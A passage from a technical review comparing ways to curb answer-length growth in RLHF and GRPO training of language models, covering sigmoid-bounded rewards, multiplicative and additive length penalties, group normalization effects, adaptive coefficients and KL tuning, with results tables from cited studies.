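Large positive scores also cause trouble. Adding a constant to every score does not change the effect of a linear penalty, but it does change the effect of multiplying by a length factor. At RLCD's average score of 4.4, the same two lengths would differ by 0.83 points, most of the 1.1 points that standard PPO gained there. The same κ could lengthen answers in one setting and shorten them severely in another because of a constant unrelated to quality.

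Li and colleagues avoid negative rewards by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt:

R = σ(R_raw(answer) − R_raw(reference))

Here R_raw is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. Any constant added to both scores cancels, and the result lies between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the predicted probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. An answer with the same score as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores two points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores four points higher gets 0.98.

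The sigmoid transformation comes from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested it using PPO without a length factor. After one epoch of training Gemma2-2B with the raw reward, answers on AlpacaEval were 2.2 times as long as the SFT model's, and the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model had fallen to 0.1%. With the sigmoid, answers were 1.3 times as long as the SFT model's and the win rate was 70.8%. A bounded reward can therefore limit length by itself, so its effect has to be measured in a separate run, as with reward scaling.

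A simpler fix is to raise negative rewards to zero before multiplying. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, which applied GRPO to sentence simplification. Their reward was a measure of overlap with a human-written reference, minus a penalty for copying the source. If the output ran more than five words over the reference, they multiplied the reward by exp(−4 × excess/reference length). The share of outputs that triggered this penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%. The fix is cruder than the sigmoid for a learned reward, because every answer below zero gets the same reward and the policy can't learn which of them is better. The factor also drops abruptly. With a 20-word reference, five extra words carry no length penalty, but a sixth cuts the reward by 70%.

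### Results with GRPO

For chat, Li and colleagues trained the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B against a reward model learned from preferences. They sampled eight answers per prompt and trained for 400 steps.

| | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
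| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, while GR³ left it almost unchanged and scored slightly higher. These scores aren't corrected for length, so a judge that preferred longer answers would have favored ordinary GRPO. GR³'s higher score is therefore stronger evidence of quality than it would be if its answers had been the longer ones.

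The mathematics runs used a rule-based reward and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. GR³ solved 60.1% of problems from the 2024 AIME with an average of 7,923 tokens, while GRPO solved 57.1% with 11,079. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GR³ used 31% fewer tokens but scored slightly lower, 41.6 compared with 42.4.

Li and colleagues also compared additive and multiplicative penalties. They report that the additive penalty lowered the task reward at every weight they tried, because training quickly shortened the answers at the expense of everything else. The text of their paper doesn't name the task or the weights, so it is unclear whether a smaller weight would have worked or whether the result applies to a learned reward.

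### Choosing the strength

A sweep on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model shows how much depends on κ.

| | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |
| κ = 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |
| κ = 0.20 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
| κ = 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
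| κ = 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| κ = 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |

At κ = 1, halving an answer of average length raises its final reward even if the answer keeps only 75% of its reward before the length factor is applied. The policy wrote very short answers on MATH500 and ended up slightly less accurate than before training, so a multiplicative length factor evidently still needs tuning.

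Li and colleagues choose κ with a calibration rule. They imagine an answer that has the group's highest reward, R_max, and exactly average length, and require that its advantage not be negative:

R_max/(1 + κ) ≥ the group's mean reward after rescaling

They measure how often this holds in a short run at the start of training, then take the largest κ for which it holds in about 99.9% of groups. They discard groups in which every answer has the highest reward, because the condition fails in such groups unless all the lengths are equal. For example, if the answers of 100 and 300 tokens are both correct, their rescaled rewards average 0.764, but a correct answer of the average length, 200 tokens, would get 0.752.

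The rule offers limited protection against a large κ because κ lowers both sides of the inequality. If all answers in a group had the same length, the condition would only require R_max to be at least the mean reward, which is always true. A large κ can therefore satisfy the rule whenever the best answer is clearly better than average.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found this with a learned reward in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. The score gain is an average over three benchmarks.

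| Strength of GR³ | Share of the score gain kept | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 17.3% |
| 0.3 | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| 0.6 | 45.4% | 49.1% |

Both columns are relative to training without length control. Every strength passed the calibration test in at least 99.9% of groups, but the strongest lost more than half the gain.

Part of the loss came from answers whose advantage changed sign. When Weng and colleagues applied GR³ with a strength of 0.3 to stored answers, the length factor reversed the sign for 5.1% of the answers scored by the learned reward model, but for only 0.1% after they converted the same rewards to zeros and ones. Small differences in quality are common when rewards are continuous, and a modest difference in length can outweigh them. Setting the reversed advantages to zero during training raised the share of the gain that was kept from 75.5% to 86.8%, with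 almost the same reduction in length.

### Hard quality thresholds

When rewards are 0 or 1, multiplying by S is equivalent to subtracting a penalty only from correct answers. The obvious way to extend this to continuous rewards is to penalize length only when R exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds in chat training. All of them led to a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and to shorter answers than the original model's.

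They blame the jump at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and an average answer above it loses 0.25, as it would with κ = 0.33. An answer with a reward of 0.59 keeps 0.59, but a slightly better one with 0.61 drops to 0.36. The policy then earns more reward just below the threshold than just above it. Multiplying the reward by a length factor avoids this jump.

A quality gate can still work in some settings. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO training for a model that predicts a shopper's next search. Reasoning length affects the reward only among answers that meet quality criteria. With the complete reward, query quality rose to 78.6%, compared with 73.2% when training rewarded quality alone, and median reasoning length fell from 62 tokens to 14. The complete reward had other new parts, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement.

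### Why a strength of 0.00133 could matter

For chat, Li and colleagues set κ to 0.00133, about 1/250 of the value for mathematics. An answer of average length then keeps 99.87% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. If R = 0.5, doubling the length from the average of 1,171 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.0007. That is about 0.0000006 per added token, less than the smallest coefficient in any of *ODIN*'s sweeps.

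Group normalization may explain how such a small penalty could halve the length of the answers. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.0007 changes the advantage by only 0.007. But the sigmoid flattens as answers beat the reference by wider margins. Two answers that beat it by 7 and 8 points receive 0.9991 and 0.9997, a gap of 0.0006. At that level, doubling the length of an average answer lowers its reward by 0.0013, more than twice that gap. GRPO then divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, so the difference in length affects the update as much as an ordinary difference in reward would.

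This would also fit the training curve, in which answers first grew longer and then shorter, because the penalty would have little effect until the rewards flattened out. This is a guess about these runs, but Weng and colleagues did try to reduce this flattening by halving the score differences before applying the sigmoid.

These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues on chat. Li and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.00133, which would have had almost no effect if they had not divided by the group's standard deviation. The weakest penalty tested here was 75 times as strong and was applied without that division. PPO doesn't normally divide by the group's standard deviation either, so 0.00133 is unsuitable for a PPO run.

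### Scaling down the rewards of later tokens

PPO can apply a length factor to individual tokens if each one has its own reward. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, trained a model to suggest web searches from a user's history. A larger language model supplied the labels for their reward model, which gave a relevant token 2 and an irrelevant one 1. They multiplied the reward of the token at position t by

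1/(1 + exp(a(t − N) − 6))

where N is a suggested length and a is the strength. The factor is close to 1 up to position N and then falls toward zero. It reaches one half 12 tokens past N when a = 0.5, and 6 tokens past N when a = 1.

In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, a = 0.5 left the output too long, while a = 1 kept its length under control. This is plausible because, ten tokens past the suggested length, the reward for a relevant token is still 1.46 at a = 0.5 but only 0.04 at a = 1. They plot response length for both values but don't compare answer quality, so we can't tell from this test whether shortening the output made the answers worse.

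A factor of this kind removes the reward for continuing but never penalizes it. That was enough here because the main problem was that every additional token, even an irrelevant one, earned a positive reward. The method would backfire if token rewards were negative, since it would shrink the punishment for bad tokens late in the answer.

### Discounting long correct answers

In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a factor with only two values in training on mathematics. They recorded the shortest correct answer found so far for each problem. A correct answer within 10% of that length earned 1, a longer correct answer earned a discounted reward d, and a wrong answer earned 0. They followed *DAPO* but normalized the advantages differently. They varied d on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

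| | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| d = 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| d = 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| d = 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| d = 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |

The runs with d = 0.3 and d = 0 clearly collapsed to short answers, even though a wrong answer never earned anything for being brief. The discount sets how much accuracy the policy will give up for a shorter answer. Suppose a long attempt at a problem is right 80% of the time and a short one 45%. With d = 0.7, the long attempt earns 0.56 on average and the short one 0.45. With d = 0.5, the long attempt earns 0.40, so the short one earns more. The recorded length also never rises, so one lucky short answer lowers the target for the rest of training.

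Bian and colleagues chose d = 0.5 as the best balance, because d = 0.7 made answers more than 50% longer. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would probably choose 0.7.

### Do additive charges always fail?

Li and colleagues conclude that additive penalties make length collapse at any weight, but the PPO trials contradict this as a general rule. On RLCD, PPO with a linear length penalty still raised the reward and produced longer answers than the SFT model, and the length penalties in *ODIN* improved the trade-off between score and length.

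The claim is more plausible for GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the answers' rewards differ only by the length penalty. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so the penalty has the same full-sized effect whether its weight is 1 or 0.001. Multiplying the reward by a length factor avoids this because all the rewards stay at zero. PPO does not include this division, so a small enough penalty has a small effect. Even with GRPO, though, the small linear penalty tested by Zhang, Huang and colleagues shortened answers on MATH500 and slightly raised accuracy.

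With a learned reward, the difference between adding and multiplying may be small. Weng and colleagues compared GR³ with the additive, group-relative method from *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which also gives a bonus to short, high-quality answers. When both methods shortened Qwen3-4B's answers by about a third, GR³ kept 75.5% of the score gain and the additive method kept 74.9%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model, the figures were 70.2% and 68.3%. The gap on Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the variation between training runs, so these results give little reason to replace a well-tuned additive penalty with a multiplicative one.

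## Charges set relative to other answers or adjusted during training

A fixed coefficient or limit stays the same for every prompt and throughout training. Li and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed limit on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with a rule-based reward for correct mathematics answers. After 800 steps, a run that truncated answers at 4,000 tokens scored 86.5% on MATH500, almost the same as ordinary GRPO's 87.2%, but on the much harder AIME 2024 it scored 32.5% to ordinary GRPO's 41.0%. Doubling the limit to 8,000 tokens raised the AIME score to only 34.8%.

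Some developers now compare each answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt, which allows longer answers to prompts that need them. Others adjust the coefficient during training. Most of this work uses GRPO.

### Nemotron 3 Nano's length control

*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a group-relative penalty used with preference rewards. NVIDIA trained the model with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt. The reward came from a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before scoring each from 1 to 5. Scoring every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle, compared each with the next, and averaged each response's two scores.

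With this reward alone, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer, which the reward model never saw, so a bias toward long answers can't be the main explanation. NVIDIA therefore controlled the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately, with the same steps for each:

1. Give each response the weight 1 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min), where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The shortest response gets 1 and the longest gets 0.
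2. Subtract the group's average weight, so that the weights add up to zero.
3. Multiply the result by 0.5 and add it to the reward.
4. Add another 0.5 to the shortest response, but only if its original reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile.

For example, answers of 200, 250, 350 and 400 tokens have weights of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. After centering and multiplying, their rewards change by +0.25, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.25. The centering keeps the average reward on its original scale but does not affect the GRPO update, which subtracts the group's mean anyway.

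The quality gate applies only to the bonus in the last step. A poor response can still gain a full point over another if both its reasoning and its answer are the shortest. For a response that also scores in the top fifth, the advantage grows to two points, half the width of the 1-to-5 scale. Unlike the hard thresholds that Li and colleagues tried, this gate never lowers the reward of an answer that crosses it.

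Dividing by the range of lengths makes the charge per token vary widely. The longest answer is always charged 0.5 more than the shortest, which is 0.0025 per token if the answers run from 200 to 400 tokens, but 0.05 per token if they run from 200 to 210.

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. It does not report how much of this came from the bonus, or what effect other coefficients would have had. The result may not hold for other models, since Qwen3-4B lost about a quarter of its score gain under the same method in trials by Weng and colleagues. Nemotron-Cascade 2, a later NVIDIA model, reuses the method.

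### Penalties built for answers that a program can check

Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used an earlier penalty based on the same range of lengths. As *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* sets it out, a correct answer receives an extra

0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

which runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives the same amount if it is negative and nothing otherwise. Brevity therefore never earns a wrong answer a bonus, but long wrong answers lose more than short ones. If the model fails a hard problem in all its attempts, the only remaining lesson is to avoid long attempts.

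Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalized only correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − w · σ((L − mean)/SD)

where σ is the logistic function, w is the strength of the penalty, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) cover the lengths of the correct answers to that prompt. With w below 1, any correct answer earns more than any wrong one. They used PPO's clipped update without a value function. The advantage was an answer's reward minus the average reward of the seven other answers to the same prompt.

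With w = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one point. Compared with training without a penalty, w = 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but by only 22% on AIME 2024. The strongest penalty, w = 0.4, shortened answers rapidly and reduced accuracy more, probably because the model had too little time to adapt.

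Li and colleagues tried both penalties in their own GRPO setup. Training collapsed with the Kimi penalty, so they omitted its results. They attribute the collapse to the penalty not being limited to correct answers. The Arora and Zanette penalty worked on hard problems but seriously hurt performance on easier ones.

| After 800 steps | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
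| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, w = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, w = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

In one MATH500-style example, the penalized model had to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees around the origin. It wrote a single garbled line of reasoning and answered −2i instead of the correct −2 + 7i.

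Li and colleagues attribute the damage to dividing by the standard deviation of length. Suppose three correct answers to an easy question have 95, 100 and 105 tokens, and three to a hard question have 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. With w = 0.2, the longest answer in each group receives 0.109 less reward than the shortest. That is a charge of about 0.011 per token on the easy question and 0.000011 on the hard one. As the model's answers to easy questions become more similar in length, the standard deviation shrinks and the charge per token rises. GR³ instead divides by the average length, which does not shrink toward zero when the lengths become similar.

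This explanation is probably incomplete. With w = 0.01, a correct answer can lose at most 0.01, yet accuracy on MATH500 still fell by 11 points. Li and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which Arora and Zanette had deliberately left out.

### When every answer earns the same reward

When all the answers in a group are correct, just as when all are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. GRPO then learns only from that penalty, and normalization scales even tiny differences up to the usual size of the training signal.

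Suppose four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens each have a reward of 1. A linear charge of α = 0.001 per token changes the rewards to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Subtracting their mean (0.75) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.112) gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With α = 0.00001, the rewards differ by only 0.001 from one answer to the next, but the advantages are exactly the same. The table shows how far the 100-token answer's advantage exceeds the 400-token answer's, and how this changes if the 200-token answer is wrong and has a reward of 0 before the charge.

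| α | All four answers correct | 200-token answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001 | 2.68 | 0.07 |
| 0.00001 | 2.68 | 0.007 |

If even one answer is wrong, α again controls the strength of the penalty, because the gap between right and wrong answers gives the rewards a spread that doesn't depend on α. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this weakens the penalty only when α is extremely small.

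Arora and Zanette derived a general version. If every answer is correct and the penalized rewards are spread evenly between 1 − w and 1, their mean is 1 − w/2 and their standard deviation is w/√12. The shortest answer's advantage is then

(w/2)/(w/√12) = √3

for any w. When they added the division back to their training, answers quickly shortened and accuracy dropped sharply. *LEAD* (2026) likewise blames the order of operations in GRPO, which adds the correctness and length rewards together before normalizing the sum.

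Mixed groups have a milder version of the problem. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. After the length penalty, the correct answers receive rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the wrong ones receive 0. The 4,000-token answer still gets more than any wrong answer, but less than the group's average of 0.255. The penalty lowers its advantage from 1 to −0.17, so training makes this correct answer less likely.

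*SmartThinker* (2026) prevents this by resetting the coefficient for each group. It requires every correct answer to earn at least the group's average. If p is the share of wrong answers and each correct answer has a length term of zero or less, the largest coefficient that meets this condition is

p / (average length term − lowest length term)

In the *DRPO* example, p is 0.5 and the length terms are −0.27, −0.40, −0.80 and three zeros. The largest allowed coefficient is 0.90, so weakening the penalty by 10% is enough to protect the longest correct answer. When every answer is correct, p is zero and the condition allows no length penalty unless the lengths are equal. This agrees with a proof by Li and colleagues that any penalty, however weak, gives at least one correct answer in such a group a zero or negative advantage.

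*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calculates the length advantage separately, among correct answers only, and multiplies it by the share of answers that are correct. A prompt that the model solves in 2 of 16 attempts therefore gets an eighth of the length pressure of one it always solves. But the method still divides lengths by their standard deviation, so small differences among short answers may continue to matter too much.

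A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, though the scores can be close when the answers are equally good. PPO mostly avoids the problem because when it normalizes advantages, it usually does so across a batch of many prompts.

### Waiting until the model can solve the prompt

The simplest schedule starts the penalty late. Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran a first stage of GRPO without a penalty, then added their small linear one. They compared this with training that never had a penalty, so the comparison does not show whether the delay itself helped.

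*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) introduces GRPO-λ, which ranks the prompts in a batch by their share of correct answers and applies Arora and Zanette's penalty only to the top 20%. Answers to the other prompts receive the ordinary reward of 0 or 1. Dai, Liu and Si trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with w = 0.2.

| Average over five benchmarks | Accuracy | Length relative to original |
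|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 81.9% | 100% |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 82.3% | 98% |
| Penalty on every prompt, before collapse | 81.9% | 55% |
| Penalty on every prompt, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 10% |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% |

When the penalty applied to every prompt, accuracy began to decline after 40 steps, whereas GRPO-λ was still stable after 100. The collapsed model scored 32.1% on AIME, down from 74.1%. Stopping training before the collapse preserved nearly all of the token savings, so the main benefit of GRPO-λ is that the developer does not have to stop at the right moment.

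GRPO-λ still divides rewards by their standard deviation, and it penalizes length on the prompts most likely to have only correct answers, where this normalization makes the penalty strongest. Limiting the penalty to a fifth of the prompts presumably keeps the total pressure low enough for the other four fifths to maintain accuracy. Dai, Liu and Si also found that accuracy was hard to maintain when too large a share of prompts was penalized, and that overly easy training data led to rapid collapse.

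Ranking prompts always puts some at the top, even in a batch where the model does badly on all of them. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) instead uses an absolute threshold. It applies no penalty until the group's accuracy reaches a set level, then increases the penalty as accuracy rises further.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also requires a minimum pass rate. It sets a reference length at a chosen percentile of the successful answers' lengths, allows some excess, and then increases the deduction with length up to a maximum. For example, if the reference is 1,000 tokens, the tolerance is 20%, and the deduction rises linearly to 0.2 at twice the reference, a successful answer of 1,150 tokens loses nothing and one of 1,600 loses 0.1. Small differences between similar answers then have no effect, which removes much of the difficulty with easy prompts.

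Preference training has no pass rate, so developers have adjusted the penalty by other means. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that both reasoning and answers became considerably more verbose as reinforcement learning progressed. Its developers strengthened the group-relative penalties used with a generative reward model and, in other tasks, began including overlong answers in the update. Alternately tightening and loosening these controls improved accuracy while keeping verbosity lower. The paper gives no coefficients or cycle lengths, so the schedule is hard to reproduce.

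### Adjusting the coefficient after each update

Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, adjust a linear charge automatically. After each update, they set

α_new = max(0, α + η(accuracy − reference accuracy))

where η controls how quickly α responds. The reference was 62%, the model's accuracy at the start. If accuracy is above this, the charge rises, and if accuracy is below it, the charge falls.

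They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics using GRPO, starting with α = 0.001. This penalty is very large for reasoning, because a 5,000-token answer loses 5 reward points and a correct answer earns only 1. With a fixed penalty, both length and accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. With the adaptive penalty, α rose at first, then fell to zero by about step 100. Answers settled at less than half their original length, and accuracy fell by less than 4 points. A much smaller fixed penalty might also have avoided the collapse.

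When η was 0.0001, α fell too slowly to prevent collapse. At 0.01, one batch with accuracy 10 points below the reference was enough to reduce α from 0.001 to zero, so the penalty swung sharply with the noise in each batch. Answers still became shorter because the penalty returned whenever accuracy recovered.

This rule would need changes for preference training. A coefficient of zero can be stable when the reward depends only on correctness, but with a reward model that scores longer answers higher, answers would start to lengthen again. That bias would also make the reward model's score a poor replacement for accuracy in the formula.

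### Choosing a token budget instead of a coefficient

In constrained optimization, the developer chooses a target and the algorithm adjusts the coefficient to meet it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues applied this approach to rewards that combine several reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). Each component is a useful guide only up to a certain score, so they constrained the policy not to exceed these thresholds. The weights on the components are Lagrange multipliers, which training adjusts according to whether the constraints hold. They also developed a way to search for the thresholds during a single run.

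Dai, Chen and colleagues adapted this to PPO with one learned reward model. They first trained without a KL term and compared the reward with a gold model's scores to find the reward beyond which further optimization stopped helping. In a second run, they aimed for that reward while keeping the policy close to its starting point. Neither method constrains length directly, although stopping at a moderate reward should also limit length growth when longer answers are the easiest way to raise the reward.

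For length, the constraint is that the average answer must not exceed a budget of B tokens. The Lagrangian is

E[R] − β · KL − α(E|y| − B)

The term αB is the same for every answer, so for any given α the policy faces an ordinary linear charge. After each batch, the algorithm updates

α_new = max(0, α + η(average length − B))

Suppose the budget is 200 tokens, the average answer has 260, and η is 0.00001. Each update raises α by 0.0006, so ten updates at that length would raise α from zero to 0.006, the rough break-even coefficient for WebGPT. Once the average falls below the budget, α declines.

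*Position* (2025) illustrates the appeal with a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. No fixed penalty in a sweep met the target exactly, but the Lagrangian method did so with a wide range of step sizes. *LACONIC* (2026) applied a multiplier to the length of mathematics answers, with an accuracy reward and budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. In every run, the average length quickly fell below the budget and stayed near it, without changes to the step size.

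A length budget B is easier to interpret than a coefficient, but a badly chosen budget can be just as harmful. If B is too low, α keeps rising until answers are short enough, even if their quality suffers. Adjusting α this way also controls only the average length, so mixed prompts cause the same problem as they do with a fixed α.

With PPO, each change in α also puts the value function out of date. Raising α by 0.0006 adds 0.12 to the expected charge on a 200-token answer. Changing α slowly is therefore safer, especially if the program applies the whole charge at the end token.

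## Raising the KL coefficient instead

PPO-based RLHF already penalizes KL divergence from the SFT model, so a developer who wants shorter answers could raise the penalty's coefficient, β. Singhal and colleagues call this the simplest intervention. They reason that a policy that stays closer to the SFT model should also write answers closer to that model's length.

### What longer answers cost in KL

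The KL divergence between two policies is never smaller than the divergence between their length distributions, so a shift in length always has a minimum price. Suppose that the SFT model's answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and that training moves the average by Δ tokens without changing the spread. If both distributions are roughly normal, the shift costs at least

Δ²/(2 · 50²)

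in KL. Growing from 100 to 230 tokens, as answers did on WebGPT, would cost at least 3.4. That is 0.14 points of reward at β = 0.04 and 0.41 at β = 0.12. The first 20 tokens of growth cost only 0.08 in KL, or about 0.01 points even at the higher β. A high β should therefore discourage large increases in length much more than small ones.

The KL penalty also adds up over tokens, so it tends to be larger for longer answers. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) wanted longer reasoning, so in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* they added a reward for length, partly to offset this. But despite the KL penalty, in their PPO runs with a reward for correctness alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer answers to mathematics problems as training went on, though not to programming problems.

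This effect depends on the program adding the KL terms together rather than averaging them. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which discusses a model trained to stay close to a teacher, shows that the summed penalty equals the average penalty times the answer's length. It recommends the average because the sum can favor shorter outputs. For a 200-token answer, the same β is 200 times as strong in the summed form, so a developer who hopes to control length with β should check which form the program uses.

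### Why β is a blunt tool

A longer answer made of likely tokens adds little KL. Suppose the SFT model ends its answer at a certain sentence break half the time, and the policy lowers that probability to 10%. This adds 0.37 to the KL, which is a penalty of 0.044 points at β = 0.12. If the policy then writes the next sentence just as the SFT model would have, that sentence adds no KL. If the sentence has 20 tokens and each raises the reward by 0.006 points, the higher chance of writing it raises the expected reward by 0.4 × 20 × 0.006 = 0.048 points, slightly more than the penalty. At β = 0.04, the penalty is only 0.015 points. A linear penalty of 0.006 points per token would cancel the whole reward gain at either β.

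Raising the KL coefficient β reduces the preference for longer answers, but it also limits useful changes. If the reward rises by 0.006 per token, then at the optimum each extra token adds 0.006/β to an answer's log weight relative to the reference policy. That is 0.15 at β = 0.04 and 0.05 at β = 0.12. A length penalty of α = 0.004 per token, with β left at 0.04, also reduces it to 0.05. But suppose two answers are equally long and one scores 0.2 points higher. Training at β = 0.04 multiplies the better answer's weight relative to the other by about 148, with or without the length penalty. At β = 0.12, the factor is only about 5.

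*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for DPO with unreliable labels. A KL constraint strong enough to prevent over-optimization can also block the large updates needed to correct errors from supervised fine-tuning. The best β depends strongly on how reliable the feedback is, so it may differ between preference datasets.

Raising β pulls the policy toward the SFT model, so if that model is already too wordy, even a very large β would leave answers too long. A per-token penalty can make them shorter than the SFT model's.

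### Tripling β in PPO

Singhal and colleagues raised the KL coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12 in PPO with their learned reward models. Larger values made it harder for training to converge, so 0.12 was close to the highest they could use.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
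| Reward, β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 5.50 |
| Reward, β = 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 5.20 |
| Win rate of β = 0.12 against β = 0.04 | 45% | 45% | 43% |

The higher β clearly restrained length only on WebGPT, where answers grew by 20 tokens instead of 130. On Stack, both averages are so close to the 256-token limit that they are weak evidence either way. On RLCD, answers were three tokens longer than with standard PPO, a difference small enough to be noise.

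The minimum KL needed to shift length plausibly explains why tripling β had little effect in RLCD. If the standard deviation there was also about 50 tokens, growing from 59 to 97 tokens requires a KL of at least 0.29, which is a penalty of at least 0.035 points at β = 0.12. At the earlier estimate of 0.020 points per token, those 38 extra tokens would raise the reward by about 0.76 points, far more than that minimum penalty.

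All three win rates are significantly below 50%. On WebGPT and Stack, they are only three points above the SFT model's 42% win rate against standard PPO. The judges' preference for longer answers may explain some of the loss on WebGPT, but hardly any on RLCD, where the two policies wrote answers of nearly the same length.

Reward scaling gave a similar length and reward on WebGPT, possibly because it also raised the effective β. Dividing the reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by that constant. Whether scaling raised the effective β here depends on the standard deviation of the rewards, which the paper does not report.

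A higher β did not shift learning toward quality either. The next table extends the earlier equal-length comparison to the high-β runs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain, β = 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length, β = 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share, β = 0.04 | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Total reward gain, β = 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Gain at equal length, β = 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
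| Share, β = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the share rose from 2.0% to 15.1% because the total gain fell by three quarters. The gain at equal length barely changed, from 0.02 to 0.03. On RLCD, the higher β cut the gain at equal length by half and the total gain by about a third, so it reduced the useful part of the gain proportionally more than the rest.

These totals do not match the average rewards in the previous table. On Stack, the high-β run's average reward in that table was 0.25 above the SFT model's 0.05, but its gain here is 0.67. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the shares are best treated as rough.

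### The same reward with 25 fewer tokens

RLCD is the only setting where Singhal and colleagues report results for both the linear length penalty and a higher KL coefficient. Both reached a reward of 5.20, but answers averaged 72 tokens with the penalty and 97 with the higher coefficient, which is 13 and 38 tokens more than the SFT model's average. Their win rates against standard PPO were almost equal, at 44% and 43%, even though judges tend to prefer longer answers. In this comparison, the penalty is clearly the better way to limit length.

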